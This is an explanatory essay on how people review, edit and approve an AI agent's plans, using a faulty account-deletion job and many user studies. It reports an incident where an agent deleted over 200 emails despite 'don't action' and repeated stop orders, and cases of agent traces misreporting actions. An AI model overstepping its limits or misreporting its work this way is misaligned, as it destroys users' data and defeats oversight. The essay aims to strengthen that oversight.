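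An earlier accident shows how much this leaves out. In January 2026, before the preview mode existed, the team's humanoid robot Alex fell while holding open a door with a spring closer. As Alex shifted its weight onto one foot, its upper body and outstretched arm also moved, and its other foot caught on the bottom of the door. A preview with a weightless ghost would probably have shown the robot walking straight through.

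Red also shows only that the arm can't reach a position, so it doesn't warn the operator if the arm will knock over a glass on the way. In the account job, the equivalent check would be whether the database can run the query. It can, so step 5 would pass. A more useful rule would colour every account with an active subscription red.

A preview can also look right when the instruction behind it is wrong. Calvert reports that the team often adjusted an arm position as a point in space and then forgot to convert it back to joint angles. The ghost looked fine, but when the robot later ran the action, the arm strained towards the old point in the room. The team now marks joint-angle actions with a small Greek theta so that an operator can tell them apart. The list of accounts has the same weakness. If all 212 accounts were test accounts today, the list would look correct, but the filter would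 still catch the bakery once it had gone a year without logging in.

People seem to judge a planned motion better when they see it in the real workspace. *ROS2MR* (2026) reports that Rosen and colleagues showed 32 people planned arm motions and asked which would cause a collision. People were more accurate and finished faster with a mixed-reality headset, which overlays the virtual arm on the real room, than with a desktop display. *ERUPT* (2025) describes a toolkit that lets the user walk around the previewed motion, check its distance from obstacles, and add virtual obstacles to keep the arm out of certain areas, all before the real robot moves.

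Showing more ghost poses at once doesn't necessarily help. *ReachVox* (2025) tested a display of several semitransparent robot poses along the path in a pilot with six people. The display made clear how much space the robot would take up, but the overlapping shapes cluttered the view and made precise planning harder, so it was dropped from the main study.

### Pictures from a learned model

A simulator needs somebody to describe the scene to it. Paxton, Bisk and colleagues (2019), in *Prospection*, instead trained a neural network to predict what the scene would look like. The network took a camera image and an instruction in ordinary English, and predicted the next subgoal, such as grasping the yellow block, and a picture of the scene after the robot had achieved it. It then predicted the next step from that picture, and could repeat this up to five steps ahead.

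The simulated robot had to stack one coloured cube on another. It succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time with instructions written by crowd workers, and 87.8 per cent with unambiguous instructions generated from a template. Part of that gap comes from errors that a picture can expose. For example, one instruction told the robot to put the blue block on the "other" one without saying which, and the model always chose red. A person who meant yellow would see the mistake in the picture. Paxton and colleagues suggested asking the user to confirm the pictures before the robot moved, but left testing this to future work.

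The pictures do not show small errors in movement. A placement counted as a success only if the block ended up within 1.5 centimetres of its target horizontally, and some runs failed after a good grasp because slight errors in the arm's later positions added up. The training data may also have biased the pictures toward success. The model learned only from the 2,370 of 5,015 attempts that succeeded, so it had no examples from which to learn to predict a collapsed stack.

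This would be the worst display for step 5. A learned model would show a plausible customer table after the deletion, which might or might not include the bakery, even though the database can supply the exact answer.

### When the agent has no written plan

All of these displays require the agent to have already worked out what it will do, but some agents compute only their next action. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested what an observer could use to predict such an agent's later actions.

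Four agents were trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can ruin a level by getting a box stuck. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game before choosing one. A third, DRC, has no such model but plays better when it has more time to compute, which suggests it does some planning inside its network. The fourth, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning.

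For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the predictor was right 40 per cent of the time when it saw only the current position and move, and 87 per cent of the time when it also saw the line of play that MuZero had explored most. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers gave the predictor the agent's activations, the numbers computed inside its network, which improved the predictions moderately.

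The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Activations didn't help at all with this prediction. The blue square didn't affect the score, and the researchers think DRC and IMPALA probably ignored it. This is a serious limit for anyone hoping to spot harm by looking inside an agent. If the account agent never considers whether a customer is paying, its activations may contain nothing about the bakery's subscription.

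A third approach was to run the agent inside a learned model of the game and watch what it did. With an accurate model, simulated runs predicted DRC's and IMPALA's moves even better than explicit plans predicted MuZero's and Thinker's. Chung and colleagues then made the model worse by shrinking it, making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, or displaying the character up to one square from its true position. This generally reduced the accuracy of move predictions from simulated runs more than those from plans. A planning agent can still follow a plan based on a faulty model, but an agent run in a faulty simulation encounters situations it has never seen and behaves oddly. In one prediction from the shrunken model, the character pushed a box through a wall. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

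These were small agents playing one game, and a neural network trained on up to 50,000 recorded moves made the predictions. A person reading a plan won't have studied that many examples. Still, the results suggest that the agent's plan is the best thing to show if the agent actually uses it to choose its actions, and that otherwise a simulation of the agent in an accurate copy of its environment is better than a look at its activations.

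For a language-model agent, the rehearsal would be a run on a copy of the database, with software recording each call. The recording provides a list of proposed actions even if the agent made no plan. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent that repeated the job might pick a different filter. The engineer should therefore approve the exact calls that were recorded.

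### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

People may miss errors even when these displays show them. The most direct evidence on whether people find them comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts. As it works, the system displays a trace, a running record of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

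In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten collections of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

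The information was often on the screen, but in text that nine of the twelve participants found too long, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Others noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One participant remarked that the agent was defeating the point by not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *Citation* display was a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. The *Specification* omitted the process and listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were right and could consult the full trace if they wanted.

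| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each display had its own three tasks, so the Specification may have had the easier ones. People using the Specification also took longer and went back to the full trace more often.

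Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows sensible steps in a sensible order and leaves out how the agent carried them out. The account job would also look reasonable as a flowchart.

For the third study, the researchers built the Specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

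Hedges' *g* measures the size of a difference by dividing the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who correctly identified a wrong answer were faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average against 271 (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent (*g* = 0.18). When people missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

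With so few people, all three estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it, running from 0.01 to 1.88. The published averages work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. With the new interface, reviewers still missed 11 errors, and they were more confident.

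The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a tick. A reviewer who relies on such a tick is trusting the agent's own claim, which the tick makes more convincing.

The second and third studies tested finished runs, and only the first let people intervene during a run. Reviewing a plan beforehand is harder in one respect, because there is no answer yet to compare with common sense and no screenshot to check. The agent also hasn't made many of its assumptions yet. For example, it didn't know it would have to estimate a youth price until it failed to find one. But the causes of the missed errors don't depend on timing. A long plan is as tedious to read as a long trace, and because a plan shows only process and no result, people's habit of accepting whatever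 looks reasonable may lead them to miss more errors there.

The Specification could also be more useful before a run than after it. For step 5, it might list the requirement "no account with an active subscription", still unchecked, and the assumption "an address containing 'test' belongs to a test account". The engineer could disagree with that assumption without reading a query. Participants in the third study similarly asked to be able to change requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. None of these studies tested whether showing the Specification before a run would raise the catch rate, and the approach depends on the agent or other software recognising the assumption.

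### How much to show

A display detailed enough to show every error is usually too long to read, but a shorter one may omit the small step where the agent goes wrong, such as picking the wrong filter. In an early six-person study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, one participant trusted the plan panel but found the execution panel overwhelming because it listed so many small steps.

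Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping all the detail and adding an overview that links to it. Participants had asked for this design, and it saved time, but they still found the amount of text overwhelming. Readers also have to decide which links to follow. In the third study, people often checked the parts where they could be sure of the answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

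It seems better to show more detail when more is at stake. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that ordinary navigation need only be logged and checked afterwards, while high-impact actions should generally have a preview or require explicit approval. For the account job, steps 1 to 4 could each take one line. Step 5 should show the command, the number of matches and the accounts with recent payments, because the deletion depends on that step. A dependency graph can help identify which steps need this detail, since it links the irreversible action to the harmless-looking steps it depends on.

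### When the description doesn't match the action

Every display that the agent writes has a further weakness: the agent may not do what it describes. This was the most common error in a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which screenshots showed that the agent had done something different from what it described. In the pizza task of the first Magentic-UI study, the trace recorded three items going into the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

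MuZero's plan predicted its moves well because MuZero uses that search to choose its moves, although it searches again before every move and can choose a different one. A language model's written plan is less closely connected to its later actions. The plan influences those actions because the model rereads it while working, but a later call can still differ from it. Similarly, the reason a model states for a choice may not be what led to that choice.

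For step 5, the agent might write "Keep only the accounts our staff created" above a command that searches for "test". An engineer who reads the sentence and skims the command will approve the wrong filter, and the review will be worse than if there had been no explanation. To prevent this, the gate should build the display from the call it is holding. It can print the command and get the list of matching accounts from the database, and the agent's wording can't alter either. Only the agent can give the reason for the filter, and the engineer should read that reason after the command and the list.

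## Editing the plan and running the corrected version

Once the engineer has found Greatest Loaf on the list at step 5, the quickest fix is to remove the four paying customers by hand and let the run continue. This corrects the list but not the filter, so the same customers will reappear the next time the job runs. A lasting fix has to change the plan, and there are several ways to do that.

| Operation | On the account job |
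|---|---|
| Change an argument | Replace the search for "test" with a check of the field that marks accounts created by staff |
| Add a step | After step 5, drop every account with an active subscription |
| Delete a step | Remove step 8 if nobody needs the count |
| Split a step | Delete ten accounts, look at the result, then delete the rest |
| Reorder steps | Send the count before the deletion instead of after it |
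| Reassign a step | The engineer picks out the test accounts and the agent does everything else |
| Give feedback in words | "Some of these are customers. Use the staff field." |
| Take over | The engineer writes and runs the deletion |

### By hand or in words

A reviewer who edits the plan directly gets exactly the change they entered. If they give feedback in words instead, the language model rewrites the plan and may misinterpret the request or change other parts of the plan.

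In *AIPOM*, Kim, Mitra and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a user's correction gets lost when a model revises a plan. Their system shows the plan as a graph next to a chat window, so the user can edit the boxes and arrows or type a request. They took 50 problems from each of two sets of mathematics questions, wrote a correct plan for each problem, and introduced one error, such as an extra step or a missing arrow. A script then gave GPT-4o detailed feedback ("add an edge between" two named steps), vague feedback ("add a missing edge"), or a direct edit that the model could complete.

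On the harder set, removing a superfluous step by direct edit always produced a plan that reached the right answer. Detailed feedback did so 52 per cent of the time, and vague feedback 42 per cent. Direct editing scored perfectly because the script entered the exact edit that reversed the damage. The result for detailed feedback is more informative, because it shows that even when a user knew what was wrong and described it precisely, the model would have failed to turn that description into a working plan almost half the time. Direct editing lost its advantage when the repair was to add a missing step. The script only inserted a placeholder and the model had to fill in the connections, which worked 11 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for detailed feedback. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones probably misread less.

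Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot with nine people from an industry laboratory. Participants accepted none of 36 flawed plans when they saw a graph and edited it directly, four when they saw the same graph and gave written feedback, and eight when they saw a written plan and gave written feedback. Direct editing took about as long as writing a comment on the graph. But every plan in the pilot was flawed, so someone who always changed something would also have accepted none.

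*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that added ways to merge and split steps and to limit written feedback to a selected part of the plan. The 13 participants rarely used only one method, and typically asked for a broad change in writing and then fixed the details by hand. They saw feedback on the whole plan as easy but unpredictable, and manual editing as more work but more predictable. Even in writing, they usually specified the fix themselves. Of their 178 messages, 169 told the planner what to do and only nine described what was wrong.

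This risk appeared in a second experiment, in which the model repaired 1,150 damaged plans. When it rewrote a whole plan to change the description of one step, it left 98.1 per cent of the other steps alone. For an eight-step plan, that means roughly one unrequested change in every eight revisions, and the changed step could be the deletion. When the model could see and rewrite only the selected part, the other steps stayed as they were. On the arithmetic problems, 90 per cent of the plans repaired this way gave the right answer when the fix was to change a description, compared with 86 per cent for whole-plan feedback. When the fix was to add a missing step, only 13 per cent did, compared with 86 per cent for whole-plan feedback.

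So to correct the filter in words, the engineer should select step 5 and describe the new filter. Letting the agent revise the whole plan is a safer way to insert a subscription check, provided the software then marks every step that differs from the old version.

### Following the repair to step 8

Suppose the engineer edits step 5 directly so that it checks the staff field. Step 3 fetched only each account's number, address and last login, so it now has to fetch the staff field too, and steps 3 and 4 have to run again. Both only read data, so running them twice does no harm. He et al. found the same kind of mismatch in 28 of their 1,150 narrow revisions, where the new part no longer fitted the inputs and outputs of the old.

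Step 5 now produces a list of 239 accounts. The list no longer includes the four paying customers. It keeps the 208 real test accounts and adds 31 staff-created accounts that the old filter missed, such as "qa-demo".

| Step | Effect of the edit | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | No |
| 3–4 | Fetch one more field and run again | No, they only read |
| 5 | New filter, 239 accounts instead of 212 | Not for the query, which the engineer has just written |
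| 6 | Replaces the saved file | No, but the gate must check that the old list is gone |
| 7 | Same wording, different accounts | Yes |
| 8 | Reports 239 deletions | No |

Step 6 is easy to overlook. If it adds the new names to the old file instead of replacing the file, step 7 will still delete the bakery.

Step 7 needs a new approval even though its text hasn't changed, because it would now delete 31 accounts that nobody has looked at. One of them may belong to a customer who signed up by phone while a salesperson filled in the form. The engineer can review a diff showing the 31 additions and four removals instead of rereading all 239 lines.

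The agent doesn't need a new plan here, because step 5 still passes a list of accounts to step 6. It would need one if the engineer changed step 7 to deactivate the accounts and keep their data for 30 days instead of deleting them. Step 8 would then report deletions that hadn't happened, and the plan would lack a step to wipe the data after the 30 days. In general, the agent has to plan again when an edit changes a step's output, or the state it leaves behind, in a way that later steps weren't written for.

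### Planning and running in turns

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of replanning into a document editor for scientists. The agent's plan appears in the document as a list, which the user can edit like any other. The user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves, and the run pauses at each of the user's steps. Users can also correct a result before the next step uses it, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a search. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. For example, a step that looks for papers similar to a given set no longer makes sense if the user changes the previous step to produce a list of authors.

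In a study in late 2024, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, on tasks from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat window). Ratings for ease of use and the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. Of the 86 completed steps in their plans, the researchers edited 28 and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted four. Cocoa replanned 14 times, or once for every two edited steps, so a reviewer who makes several edits can expect to run a partly new plan. The chat window had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the benefit of editing a plan from that of switching between planning and running.

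In the lab, participants gave the agent almost every step, partly out of curiosity and partly to save time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and writing. One participant often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea, which they didn't trust the agent to handle.

After an edit, Cocoa can rerun the rest of the plan automatically. That is harmless in a literature search, but on the account job the remaining steps include the deletion at step 7. The run therefore has to pause for approval before step 7 every time, including during an automatic rerun.

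Replanning also makes the reviewer wait. In *Interactive Speculative Planning* (2024), a fast but less accurate agent drafts steps ahead while a slower one checks and refines them, and the reviewer can interrupt to correct a step or supply one sooner. If the engineer replaces the draft of step 5, the system must discard any drafts of steps 6 to 8 that relied on the old filter. This loses little work as long as those steps are only drafts, but an agent that also ran its steps ahead of the reviewer could have deleted the accounts before the correction arrived.

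At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, mistakes can affect a running machine. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the agent software in its control room. The agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Every step that controls the machine needs a person's approval, though steps that only read data can run without it.

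In their example, an operator asked for a script to move sets of magnets through their range and back, stopping at 30 points to measure the beam size. The request said to get the range from the past three days' records. Neither the range nor the script exists when the operator sees the plan, just as the account list doesn't exist until the search has run. Osprey can pause a second time before the generated code runs, and it saves its state so the run can resume from the same point. Hellert and colleagues report that the measurement succeeded, but they don't report how often operators catch a bad script.

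*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar review for agents that run in a terminal, the plain text window programmers use. The software shows each step of the plan as a card on a browser page, which can be open on a phone. The user can reorder or remove cards and attach conditions to them. In one demonstration, the agent planned to train an image classifier, and it followed the user's instruction to save a copy of the model every ten rounds of training. The paper presents three such demonstrations and no controlled study.

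### Correcting a movement

A robot's next movement can consist of 50 commands with 23 numbers in each, which is too much for a person to edit line by line. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that uses a sentence to correct the movement. The sentence comes from a second AI model, MetaBrain, so this is not yet human review. A person could in principle write the sentence instead, but the researchers trained the system on MetaBrain's wording and didn't test it with people's.

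In the paper's example, a robot is placing a coffee filter on a cup when one edge of the filter's ring slips below the rim. Pushing further down would wedge it. The correction works as follows:

1. The software pauses the remaining commands. MetaBrain looks back over what the robot has done since things were last in order, while other programs locate the ring and the cup.
2. MetaBrain writes an instruction to lift the ring, align it with the opening and lower it again.
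3. The robot takes new pictures, and its action model proposes the 50 commands it would run without any correction.
4. An encoder, a small neural network, combines the instruction, the locations, the record of the failed attempt and the uncorrected proposal into a single set of numbers.
5. The action model generates the movement again. Halfway through its 18 layers, another small network, the adapter, uses those numbers to adjust the model's internal values. The adjustment can differ from command to command, so the arm can rise first and approach later.
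6. The software checks that the pictures are still current, that the joints can make the movement, and that nothing is in the way. If the scene has changed in the meantime, it takes new pictures and generates the movement again.
7. The robot runs at most 32 of the 50 commands and then checks the result.

It stops trying after three attempts or 60 seconds. The uncorrected proposal is included because a word like "realign" only has a definite meaning relative to what the arm was about to do. A language-model agent revising a rejected plan needs the old plan for the same reason.

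### When "ask first" is only an instruction

AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that tell the agent to submit its proposals and wait. This makes it easy to install, because any agent that can follow instructions can use it without being modified. It also means that the agent waits only if it keeps following the instructions.

An incident in February 2026 shows how that can fail. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

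Yue's explanation, which Willison reproduces, is that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. The summary left out her instruction. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as a common problem with compaction, and their software lets the user edit the summary before the agent relies on it.

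Her messages telling it to stop failed too. In about two minutes they went from "Do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally ran to the computer to stop it there. The instruction to ask and the order to stop were both text for the model to read, and nothing between the model and the mailbox enforced either.

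A better summary might have saved the emails, but a model can also disregard an instruction that it still has. A gate doesn't depend on the model remembering or following instructions. If the agent's password for the mailbox allows only reading, and only the gate holds the password that allows deletion, the agent can't delete the emails by itself. The gate must be the only route to deletion, since an agent that finds the second password in a file can bypass the gate.

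Makers of agent software now supply such gates. With *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, the developer lists the tools that need approval, and the software saves the state of the run while a person decides.

According to LangChain's accompanying guide, *Human in the loop*, the model may reconsider its approach after a large edit and run the tool again. For example, if the engineer changes a held deletion into a deactivation, the agent may notice that the accounts still exist and try to delete them again. The gate has to treat the second deletion as a new request, and the engineer should send the agent a reason with the edit.

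"Reject" also differs from "respond", which is for questions the agent asks the user. The model treats the user's answer as the tool's successful result. An engineer who picks "respond" by mistake and types "no, don't delete these" prevents the deletion, but the agent may treat the step as done and report 239 deletions at step 8.

### Tying the approval to one action

A gate must also ensure that the action it releases is the one the person saw. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. The scan still identifies the employee as the approver, but she has not approved the changed order. He argues that a material change should cancel the approval, and that the record should include the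 version of the transaction shown on the screen.

Software can do this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from data. In practice, changing any character of the data changes the code. When the engineer approves step 7, the gate stores the fingerprint of what it displayed. It computes the fingerprint again just before releasing the action, and if the two differ, it holds the action and requests approval again.

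The fingerprint should cover the command, the name of the database and the contents of the file. The command at step 7 amounts to "delete every account in the file" both before and after the repair, so if the gate fingerprints only the command, an approval for one list will release any other, including a file that the agent has rewritten since the approval. The approval should also work only once, or a repeated call could use it again.

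Even if the fingerprint matches, circumstances may have changed since the plan was approved. If the engineer approves the deletion on Friday evening and the agent runs it on Monday, a customer on the list may have logged in over the weekend. Setting an expiry time on the approval limits this risk. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example for a narrowly defined action.

That limit is separate from how long a request may wait for an answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes gates that can wait for months. Its sample program for approving expenses waits up to seven days. If nobody has answered by then, the program stops with an error and the expense doesn't go through, which is how management by consent should treat silence. But the program checks the expense only before the wait, not after the approval. This does little harm when the request fixes the amount, but a list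 of idle accounts could be a week out of date by the time somebody approves it.

For the account job, the engineer can write the conditions into the deletion, so that the database deletes an approved account only if, at that moment, it still has no login in the past 365 days and no active subscription. Accounts can then drop off the approved list, but none can be added. The company can let the job run without new approval when accounts have only dropped off, and require new approval for any other change. Otherwise the engineer would get another prompt every time a customer on the list logged in, and people stop reading a prompt they see too often.

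### What becomes of a correction afterwards

AgentClick can store a correction as a standing rule so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. When a user edits or deletes something and gives a reason, the software records this in a file that the agent reads in later runs. In one demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone and emoji in a reply about a presentation, and the agent wrote its next reply in the same style without being told.

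This helps if the next email is from the same colleague, but the reply could be inappropriate if it is from a customer whose data the company has just lost. A single correction can fit many rules. The engineer's repair of step 5 could mean "in this database, use the staff field to find test accounts", "never identify accounts by their address", or "accounts created by staff are test accounts". Under the third rule, the agent would delete the customer who signed up by phone. The software should therefore ask the engineer for the reason and where the rule applies, then show the rule's wording before saving it. AgentClick lets users review changes to the agent's memory before it stores them.

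A saved rule is still text for the model to read, so the agent can lose or ignore it, as OpenClaw did with Yue's instruction. A file of saved rules is fine for preferences about tone, but a rule that protects paying customers belongs in the gate, which can hold any deletion that includes an active subscription.

Corrections can also become training data. For the coffee robot, the researchers took recorded demonstrations, had the action model propose a movement at selected moments, and kept the cases where the proposal differed sharply from what the demonstrator did next. MetaBrain then described each difference in words, which produced at most 39 hours of examples for training the encoder and the adapter. The researchers acknowledge that these examples don't quite match the situations the robot gets into after a real failure, because it never ran the bad proposals.

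Records of people's edits to plans would come from real work, but they would also contain the reviewers' mistakes, and a reviewer might have left a plan unedited without reading it. The engineer can delete a bad rule from a file in a minute, but a model that has learned such errors usually needs more training to remove them. The robot's designers reduced this problem by leaving the original action model unchanged and putting everything learned from corrections into the added networks, which they can switch off.

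## When corrections improve the result and when they harm it

The engineer's fix to step 5 saves the bakery because the filter was wrong and the engineer knew why. But reviewers also edit plans that were already right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured the effects of both kinds of edit in one experiment, with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks.

The agent ran six errands in a simulation, using GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. It first wrote a plan for each errand and then turned each main step into exactly one action. The plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws, and the plans for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were sound.

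The researchers split the participants into four groups of about 60. One group had no say in either stage. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the agent then acted alone. A third had to accept the plan but checked each action before it ran, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. The last group could edit the plan and also checked each action. Everyone earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

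The table gives the share of runs that ended in the right result.

| Errand | Where the error arose | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | In the plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms | Nowhere | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | In an action | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

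In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent made only the first. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but only about one in nine got the right result, even though a tutorial had told them that each main step becomes one action. People who only checked actions never got the right result, because they couldn't add a step once the agent had started.

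In one task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at eight in the evening. The agent's plan needed no editing, and when people could edit it, the share of correct results fell from 95 to 75 per cent. When the researchers excluded the plans that participants had made worse, the share went back up to 94 per cent, so almost the entire loss came from harmful corrections.

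The paper doesn't report which edits harmed the results. The plan's first step was headed "Set the alarm for every day", while the line below it correctly gave Monday to Friday, so a hasty reader may have tried to fix an error that wasn't there. Deletions were also the most common structural edit in the experiment (394, against 183 additions and 126 splits), and deleting a step removed everything under it. Some participants asked for an undo button.

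On average, being involved in both stages raised the share of correct results only from 54 to 56 per cent, because losses on some errands offset gains on others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Doing both also took more effort, and the researchers paid people who did so for ten minutes beyond the planned 30.

These figures are much worse than the ones assumed for the account job, where a careful reviewer repaired 60 per cent of bad plans and spoiled 1 per cent of sound ones. Suppose that plan editing repairs 10 per cent of bad plans, as in the currency errand, and spoils 20 per cent of sound ones, as in the alarm errand. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, editing is worthwhile only when more than two plans in three are bad, even ignoring the reviewer's time. In the flight errand, which also had a sound plan, editing lowered the share of correct results by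 only six points. Using that figure instead of 20 per cent lowers the threshold to 38 per cent.

An engineer working on a familiar database should do better than people who have just learned a plan format and are handling imaginary money. Still, a company shouldn't assume without checking that its reviewers rarely spoil a sound plan.

### Errors that the plan doesn't contain

Editing the plan could not fix the error in the trip to Japan, because the plan correctly told the agent to show the possible itineraries and get one confirmed. When the agent reached that step, it usually chose route 1, which didn't match the request, instead of route 2, which did. People who had seen only the plan had nothing to object to, but those who saw the action before it ran could compare the route with the request. The share of correct results in this second group rose, but only to 23 per cent.

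Across all six errands, the researchers rated the plan as perfect in 717 runs, but 235 of those runs failed. In 49 per cent of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, such as the route. In another 49 per cent it produced no usable action, and in the remaining few it chose the wrong action. An unusable action tends to produce an error message, but an action with a wrong detail can run without one, so a person has to see the exact action to catch the mistake.

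Some flaws in a plan also do little damage. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, but the agent still completed the errand in 78 per cent of runs. When people edited that plan and left the actions to the agent, it completed the errand in 66 per cent of runs. The drop may be due to chance, but letting people edit the plan clearly didn't improve the result.

Newer agents also depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of failed delegation, including Reddit posts. It counts 763 reports of an agent leaving the expected course, for example by departing from a plan it had agreed with the user, and 117 of an agent making an unexpected plan. Users who fix a bad plan may not report it, so bad plans are probably underreported. But a ratio of more than six to one is a good reason to keep reviewing after the plan is approved.

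One response is to review the work a step at a time. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses after each meaningful change to show the formula it has applied, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user reviews each step after it has run but before the next one builds on it. That is acceptable in a spreadsheet, where the user can go back, but it would be no use at step 7 of the account job.

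Sixteen people each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent that applied all its changes at once and then summarised them. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the simpler version. Several said PISTA had shown them errors they would otherwise have missed. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants would not have found these errors by checking afterwards, but they base this on what participants said. They did not test how many of the same errors a second group would find in a finished spreadsheet.

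It's also unclear how much of the difference came from the pauses. Before starting, PISTA drew up an editable list of requirements, and five participants said this list had flagged discrepancies. The count of problems found also includes some that the tool detected.

PISTA hardly improved the results. Participants met 53 per cent of each task's five requirements with PISTA, on average, and 50 per cent without it. It had a clearer effect on how well they understood the work. With PISTA, they gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done and why, and their corrections averaged 13 words, against 28 without it. Being able to explain a formula accurately is useful to someone who has to answer for the spreadsheet, even if the totals are no better.

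PISTA also limits the damage from a bad edit. In an earlier test with eight people, five were reluctant to change a step because they couldn't predict how later steps would change. The finished system therefore keeps the original sequence when an edit affects later steps, and builds a second sequence beside it. Fifteen of the 16 participants used this feature, usually several times.

The engineer could do the same with step 5 by running the old and new filters and comparing the two lists before anything is deleted. If the new filter is worse, the comparison has a good chance of showing it, and the engineer can still use the old one.

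### Help from a user who knows more

Even a reviewer who spots an error may not know how to fix it. The evaluation of Microsoft's Magentic-UI comes close to testing what happens when the user does know more than the agent.

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a lead agent writes the plan and assigns each step either to a specialised agent or to the user. The lead agent revises the plan after each edit or comment from the user, until the user accepts a version. It needs the user's approval again to make a new plan partway through the task.

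A separate check, the action guard, applies to single actions. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always waits for the user's approval before uploading a file, but never before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button might do anything from opening a menu to placing an order, so a language model decides whether that click needs approval. The user can also set how often the system asks for approval, according to Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

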